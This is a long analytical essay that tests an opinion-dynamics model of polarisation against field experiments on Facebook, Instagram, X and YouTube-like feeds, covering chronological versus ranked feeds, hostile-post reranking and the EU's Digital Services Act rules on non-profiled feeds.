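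Opinions can polarise without repulsion, as in the model by Baumann and colleagues. According to *Opinion dynamics*, Mäs and Flache provided some experimental support for this in 2013 by showing that exchanging arguments can explain polarisation without repulsion.

### Posts that change nothing

In the model, almost every delivered post changes its reader's opinion. In the second experiment by Takács and colleagues, about 58 per cent of responses did not change after participants saw their partner's opinion. The share fell to 37 or 38 per cent once the partners had also exchanged arguments.

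Responses stayed the same 75 per cent of the time when the two opinions were closest, and 51 per cent of the time otherwise. If the chance that a post had no effect were the same at every distance, the model would only run more slowly. Adding the observed pattern would probably keep more agents near the centre, because agents tend to collect where they move least and, under uniform posting, an agent at 0 is on average 0.5 from a post, while an agent at +1 is 1 away.

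Researchers can also mistake attraction for repulsion when they don't know which posts a person read. Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* how this happens when researchers compare a person's opinion with the average of everyone that person could have seen. Suppose a user at 0 follows accounts at +0.6, -0.9 and -0.9, reads only the first and moves to +0.1. The user has moved toward the account they read, but away from the average of all three, which is -0.4. A general trend in opinion can cause the same mistake if researchers ignore it. Random assignment protects the Twitter experiment from mistaking such a trend for repulsion, but field studies without random assignment are more exposed to both problems.

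Thompson and colleagues fitted models to 15 datasets, with and without the assumption that people attend to one source at a time and often ignore it. Including this unobserved attention improved predictions on 14 of the datasets, and typically helped far more than changing the assumed reaction curve. In the model by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, letting users overlook posts may therefore matter more than finding the exact opinion distance at which attraction ends.

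### What people share and whom they attack

The best evidence here on posting comes from field data. *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation* (Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark, 2026) analysed more than 400,000 Dutch tweets about Zwarte Piet, a holiday character traditionally played in blackface. It used machine learning to classify users as supporters or opponents of the character, and their mentions of other users as friendly or hostile.

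Only 3.5 per cent of retweet ties connected the two sides. Given the sizes of the two groups' retweet networks, about 34 per cent would have done so if users had retweeted without regard to side. This gap is strong evidence against uniform posting, although part of it may arise because users saw fewer posts from the other side. Retweeting looks much more like similarity posting.

Mentions showed the opposite pattern, with 64.5 per cent crossing between the sides. Across all types of contact, 81.6 per cent of relations between the sides were negative, while 96.6 per cent of relations within a side were positive. Users therefore engaged with opposing content to criticise it, as polarised posting assumes. But only a third of the character's supporters and 18 per cent of its opponents had any negative relations, and a small, very active group of supporters made a large share of the attacks.

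Polarised posting exaggerates this behaviour. Under that rule, half of the posts by an agent at +1 are more than 1 away from its own opinion. In the Dutch debate, about 15 per cent of the clearly positive or negative relations between users were negative. The comparison is rough because the Dutch figure counts pairs of users instead of posts, and the people who labelled the training data often disagreed about whether a mention was hostile. The Dutch data also left out quote tweets, in which users share a post with their own comment, so they probably miss some of the sharing that polarised posting describes.

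A realistic population might therefore consist mostly of similarity posters, with a minority who also attack. With equal reception and the model's own reaction rule, the similarity posters would start a central peak and the polarised posters would then reinforce it. So the model would predict agreement, which Keuchenius and colleagues did not observe, although the Dutch users did not start out evenly spread.

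The model also treats criticism as endorsement, which is harmless only because repulsion exactly mirrors attraction. Suppose an agent shares an item at -1 to mock it, and a friend at +0.5 sees it. If the post counts as an endorsement of -1, it is 1.5 away from the friend and repels them, moving them up by 0.05 on average. If it counts as support for +1, it is 0.5 away and attracts them, moving them up by the same amount. With attraction only, the first reading would move the friend down and the second would move them up. A model with weaker repulsion would therefore have to represent whether users are praising or attacking what they share.

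### Dropping people who disagree

The Twitter experiment is a limited test of unfollowing, because participants could drop the automated account at any time. About 57 per cent of invited Republicans agreed to follow it, and 57 per cent of the invited Republicans in the final analysis followed it for the whole month. Both figures were about 65 per cent for Democrats. Few people who accepted therefore seem to have left, even though the Republicans on average moved away from the views they read. In the model, a tie between agents who stayed 1.5 apart would almost always be broken within ten posts. However, participants had a financial reason to stay, so the experiment shows that people can tolerate opposing accounts, not that they normally would. The refusals can't be counted as political either, because nobody invited knew what the account would post.

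Takács and colleagues measured liking, which should affect whether people keep a tie. Liking fell as disagreement grew in both experiments. In the first, the best-fitting curve never dropped below neutral. In the second, when the researchers did not try to create dislike, the curve fell below neutral at about 64 points of disagreement, or 1.28 on the model's scale, and liking was about 40 out of 100 at the greatest distance. These results support the assumption that people tolerate moderate disagreement. They give less support to a rule under which an agent always drops a complete opponent after moving away from one post, especially since participants were rating strangers and knew only one of their opinions.

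The same participants moved toward the opinions of people they liked less. Unfollowing in the model depends on repulsion, so without repulsion no one would unfollow anyone, and the process that produced echo chambers on random networks would never begin. A more realistic rule would let people unfollow a contact they dislike even if the contact's post had persuaded them a little. The result would then depend on whether opinions converge before the ties between opponents disappear, as in the model by Sasahara and colleagues.

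More contact might also reduce the dislike that leads people to cut ties. Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with a two-month Facebook experiment of this kind, in which news from opposing outlets reduced affective polarisation. People may react differently to friends than to news outlets, and they can come to like the other side more without agreeing with it. But if the effect extends to personal contacts, an algorithm that delivers opponents' posts could help preserve friendships, whereas in the model it destroys them.

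## Experiments that changed what real feeds show

The reception rule corresponds to a real platform's ranking algorithm, which several teams have changed for thousands of people to measure the effects. These experiments match the model only loosely. In the model, delivery depends only on the distance between two users' opinions, but the researchers also sorted posts by date, source or tone. Some measured opinions on issues, which b represents, while others measured affective polarisation, or dislike of the other political side, which the model leaves out.

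### Fewer posts from one's own side, or more

The experiment closest to changing φ took place on Facebook around the 2020 US election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, estimated the political leaning of 23,377 consenting users and of their friends, pages and groups. For three months, Facebook ranked everything from like-minded sources lower, political or not, in the feeds of a random half of these users.

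Like-minded sources supplied 36 per cent of the posts the treated group saw (92 of 255 a day), compared with 54 per cent in the control group (143 of 267). Posts from the other side rose from about 55 to 71 a day, and most of the remaining space went to sources without a clear leaning. In the model, this is a small step from type II reception at φ = 0 toward φ = π/2, the region that produced echo chambers in simulations with unfollowing. The step is small because treated users still saw more posts from their own side than from the other.

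The researchers measured eight attitudes after the election, including ideological extremity, issue positions and affective polarisation. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the data ruled out effects of 0.12 or more on any of them. For opinions spread evenly over the model's scale, 0.12 standard deviations is 0.07, less than an agent moves after a single post. The average treated user saw about 23,000 posts during the experiment, of which about 1,600 would have been political at the typical Facebook share of 7 per cent. An agent's moves partly cancel out, so the comparison doesn't give the true size of a step, but it suggests that real opinions are much harder to move than simulated ones.

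Treated users' behavior also counteracted the change, since they were more likely than the control group to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they did see, and less likely to engage with posts from the other side. Nyhan and colleagues add that, for ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content but did not test increasing it, which might have had a larger effect.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, did test an increase, using videos. They built a site that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage and recommendations collected from YouTube. Participants watched up to five videos and chose each new one from four recommendations. The balanced version recommended two videos supporting each side, while the slanted version recommended three that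 agreed with the video just watched and one that opposed it. Type II reception at φ = 0 would produce the same three-to-one ratio if the two camps were about 1.2 apart.

The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. Opinions hardly changed. The two exceptions came from the third of the four experiments. On an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives ended 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended 0.05 more conservative. The larger effect equals 0.1, or one step, on the model's scale. The researchers found no consistent effect on affective polarisation.

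The sample of 8,883 participants across the four experiments was large enough to make these results informative, and the first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on the index. Moderates' opinions also differed somewhat depending on which side's video they saw first, so the method could detect persuasion when it occurred. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than sequences that did not.

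The average session in the main experiments lasted 23 minutes, though, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small, susceptible group. Their site also held the supply of videos fixed, whereas creators on YouTube can respond to a new algorithm by making different videos.

### Turning the ranking off and on

A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts in order of time. It is the closest real equivalent of equal reception, but frequent posters still take up more of the feed, and users miss any posts below the point where they stop scrolling.

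In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, part of the same 2020 project, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. After three months, neither issue polarisation nor affective polarisation had changed significantly.

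The ranked feed changed during the experiment, which complicates the comparison. In November 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used separate data from Meta to show that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent during this period. Guess and colleagues had found 41 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole drop and had applied throughout the experiment, the difference under the usual algorithm would have been only about 22 per cent. The true figure is probably between 22 and 41 per cent, since the experiment had already run for more than five weeks when the changes began.

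Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports the original team's reply that its results had always been a comparison with the algorithm in use at the time, and that its overall conclusions still stood. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, agreed that Meta had announced them publicly but said the researchers had not discussed them much. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* makes the broader complaint that academics in such projects depend on the company's own classifiers and data collection.

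The dispute is mainly about misinformation, but it also matters for polarisation. The emergency changes may have made the ranked feed less divisive than usual, in which case switching to a chronological feed would have had less effect. Repeating the experiment can't settle the point because, as Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Facebook and Instagram have changed since 2020.

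*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without the platform's help. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about three-quarters had used the ranked feed before the study and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the ranking on and switching it off.

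A browser extension recorded what some participants would see in each feed. News organisations supplied 11 per cent of posts in the ranked feed and 27 per cent in the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27 per cent in the ranked feed and 21 per cent in the chronological one. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts were 1.0 point more common.

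Moving people from a chronological feed to a ranked one changed whom they followed. At the end, 11.7 per cent of those who were moved followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference: 0.5 to 7.0 percentage points). The extra political activists followed by the group that moved were all conservative.

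Their opinions also shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21) on an index of policy priorities and views on current events. For example, 25 per cent of those switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological one. About 15 per cent of participants did not report keeping to their assigned feed most of the time, so the effect on those who did may have been slightly larger. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation showed almost no change (-0.004).

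Switching the ranking off did not reverse the change in opinions. An equal and opposite effect would have been -0.12, but the estimate was 0.017, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people had followed. After seven weeks of ranking, even the chronological feeds of newly switched users contained about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts. People who turn the ranking off keep following the accounts it led them to, so an experiment that turns it off after years of use, as on Facebook, can miss its earlier effects.

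Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment react differently to ranking. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

X's ranking does not correspond to any value of φ. The reception curves treat opinions of -0.8 and +0.8 alike, so they cannot favour one side. Agents also receive posts only from friends, while X shows posts from strangers too. The extension by de Arruda and colleagues in which some accounts get priority would be a closer match if most of those accounts were on the same side. Their stubborn extremists were split equally between the two ends of the opinion range, so their results give no direct prediction for X.

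Average opinion can also shift without any change in polarisation, as when everyone moves the same distance in the same direction. On X, the shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. That would widen the gap between the parties, although Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

### Moving posts because of their content

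Reception in the model does not depend on what a post contains, so experiments that move posts based on their content resemble a change in the posting rule more than a change in φ. For example, if a feed hides attacks on the other side, readers see something closer to similarity posting, even if their friends are polarised posters.

Removing unreliable sources had the weakest effect. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), a commentary by the university's Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, describes a new analysis from the 2020 project. For three months, the researchers filtered the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 consenting users to cut posts from sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70 per cent, but none of the ten outcomes measured on each platform,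 including polarisation, changed. Rizoiu points out that the treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day. The filtering also came on top of Meta's emergency measures.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile political posts up or down in the ranked feeds of 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before they saw it. A language model then checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. *Science* published a version of the study in 2025.

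After three days with their normal feeds, participants spent seven days in one of two experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so treated users saw 91 per cent fewer of them. In the second, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

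Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval: 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan dislike. Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects went in the expected opposite directions, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. Anger and sadness also changed while participants were using X, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

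The two treatments had effects of similar size, although one changed the number of hostile posts much more than the other. At the start, participants saw roughly 17 hostile posts a day, so one group saw about 15 fewer and the other about 4 more. Adding a hostile post may therefore have a larger effect than removing one, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

The browser extension lets researchers test changes to a platform's features without the platform's cooperation. Such tests have usually required that cooperation, which companies rarely give, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), which summarises a commentary on the study. Researchers have since used the method on other platforms. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports an experiment with 9,386 desktop users.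 Some kept their normal feeds, and the others each received one of five alternative algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. The test ran from September 2024 to February 2025, and the extension could add and remove posts as well as reorder them, according to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

One of the algorithms favoured posts that people in both parties endorsed. Another did the same but also removed toxic posts, and a third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. Stafford reports in *Another algorithm is possible* that all of the algorithms reduced affective polarisation relative to normal feeds. The average reduction was only 0.03 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Half a year of treatment had no more effect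 than a week of hiding hostile posts on X, although the algorithms and measures differed.

Engagement changed little. Participants spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported more negative experiences on social media, which suggests that a less polarising feed is not necessarily more pleasant.

The table separates the outcomes of the main experiments. Dashes mark outcomes that were not among the main results.

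| Experiment | What people saw | Whom they followed | Issue opinions | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | a third less from like-minded sources | – | no measurable effect | no measurable effect |
| Liu and colleagues | more videos from the side they had started with | – | little or no effect | no consistent effect |
| Guess and colleagues | more political content, less incivility on Facebook | – | no significant effect | no significant effect |
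| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking on | more activists, less news | more conservative accounts | 0.12 SD more conservative | no effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking off | fewer activists, more news | no significant change | no effect | no effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 91% fewer hostile posts | – | – | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 23% more hostile posts | – | – | 2.5 degrees colder |
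| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | feeds from five other algorithms | – | – | 0.03 SD lower |

Few of the treatments changed what people thought, although all of them changed what people saw. Affective polarisation changed only when researchers selected posts for their content. Changing how many posts came from each side had no measurable effect. So the distance between users, the only thing reception depends on in the model, may matter less on real platforms than the tone of their posts.

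### One treated user among untreated friends

All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, whereas the simulations change the algorithm for everyone. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, about 11,700 of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020 saw fewer like-minded posts. That is about one in 20,000. If the researchers had picked these users at random, someone with 500 friends would have had about a 1 in 40 chance of having a friend among them. Everyone else kept posting as before, so the experiment left out any effect that passes from one user to the next.

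A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a new feed directly shifts each user's opinion by δ, and each user also picks up a share s of the average shift among their friends. An experiment on isolated users measures δ. If everyone gets the new feed, the total shift x satisfies

x = δ + s × x, so x = δ / (1 - s)

When s is 0.5, the effect on the population is twice the effect on an isolated user, and when s is 0.9, it is ten times as large. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations, too small for most experiments to detect, would then become 0.3. But none of these experiments measured s. If people react against their friends' shifts, s is negative and the experiment overstates the effect on the population. If δ is exactly zero, the effect on the population is also zero.

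In the opinion model, an experiment could miss a large effect even with perfect measurements. For example, a population with polarised posting, equal reception and fixed friendships might have settled into two equal camps, at -1 and +1. An experimenter then switches one agent to type II reception at φ = π/2, which favours posts from opponents. Both camps post the same mix of items, so the agent still reads the same mix. If half of its friends are in each camp, it receives half as many posts as before, whatever its own opinion. It therefore moves half as often but otherwise behaves the same. In the long run it spends as much time at each opinion as an untreated agent, so the experimenter would conclude that the algorithm has no effect on opinions.

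If the experimenter then switched everyone to the new rule, the two camps would become unstable. In the earlier simulation with almost the same φ, nearly the whole population ended at one extreme.

The example shows that null results from individual users could hide a large effect on the population, but it is not evidence that they do. An algorithm with no effect would give the same null results. The example also depends on polarised posting and on strong repulsion, which is much less common in people than in agents. A claim that such feedback occurs on Facebook needs evidence of the feedback itself, for instance from an experiment that changes the feeds of whole communities and compares those communities with others.

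On X, the ranking changed whom people followed, and those accounts then changed what they saw, even in a chronological feed. This is direct evidence of feedback through a single user's own choices, which an experiment on individuals can detect. Evidence of feedback between users is thinner. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports that small changes to how an algorithm sorts content can shift both polarisation in groups and the accuracy of their beliefs. Studying groups suits this question better than studying isolated users, but people on a platform can also follow and unfollow millions of others.

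Keijzer and Mäs argue that before judging personalised feeds, researchers need to study how individuals respond, what their immediate contacts show them, and how the whole network is structured. They suggest using well-calibrated simulations as "crash-tests" for new algorithms before companies release them. Fitted opinion models have a poor record of predicting change, which for now limits how far anyone should trust such a test.

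In the simulation where one camp absorbed the other, each agent had about 15,000 turns. If a comparable process occurs on real platforms, a week or even three months of treatment may also be too short for it. Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments and for experiments with new users, whose networks the algorithm has not had years to shape.

### Choosing a feed

Some users can already change their own reception rule. Before the X experiment began, 24 per cent of participants were using the chronological feed, which they had to choose because the ranked feed was the default. This suggests that most people stay with the default. Those using the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than the others and used X more often, particularly for news. The participants were active American users in 2023 who agreed to take part in a study, so the 24 per cent figure may not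 hold for all users or for other platforms.

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data to predict things like a person's interests or behaviour. The rule has applied to the first such platforms since August 2023, but it doesn't require them to make the version without profiling the default.

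In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram had returned users who chose a non-profiled feed to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. The court ordered Meta to preserve the choice for users in the Netherlands, and Meta said it would appeal.

In the model's terms, a platform that doesn't profile its users cannot estimate how far apart their opinions are, so it cannot apply any of the reception curves, whether they favour like-minded friends or opponents. It could still show everyone the most popular posts instead of a chronological feed, which would reproduce part of what ranking does now. On X, posts in the ranked feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed.

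The platforms also have little reason to promote chronological feeds, since people given one in the 2020 experiment spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. Switching may change little for someone who has used a ranked feed for years, because the X results suggest that the accounts they already follow would keep supplying much of the same political content. The choice might matter more to people who make it when they join, but none of these experiments tested new users.

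Browser extensions like those in the recent experiments also let users rerank a feed without the company's permission, but these extensions worked only on desktop computers, which leaves out everything people read on their phones. Legal access to data could help outsiders check what the platforms' own feeds do. Bagchi and colleagues think the Digital Services Act could allow independent audits if regulators enforce it properly, and they want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms. Otherwise, researchers who compare two feeds may not know that one of them changed during the study.
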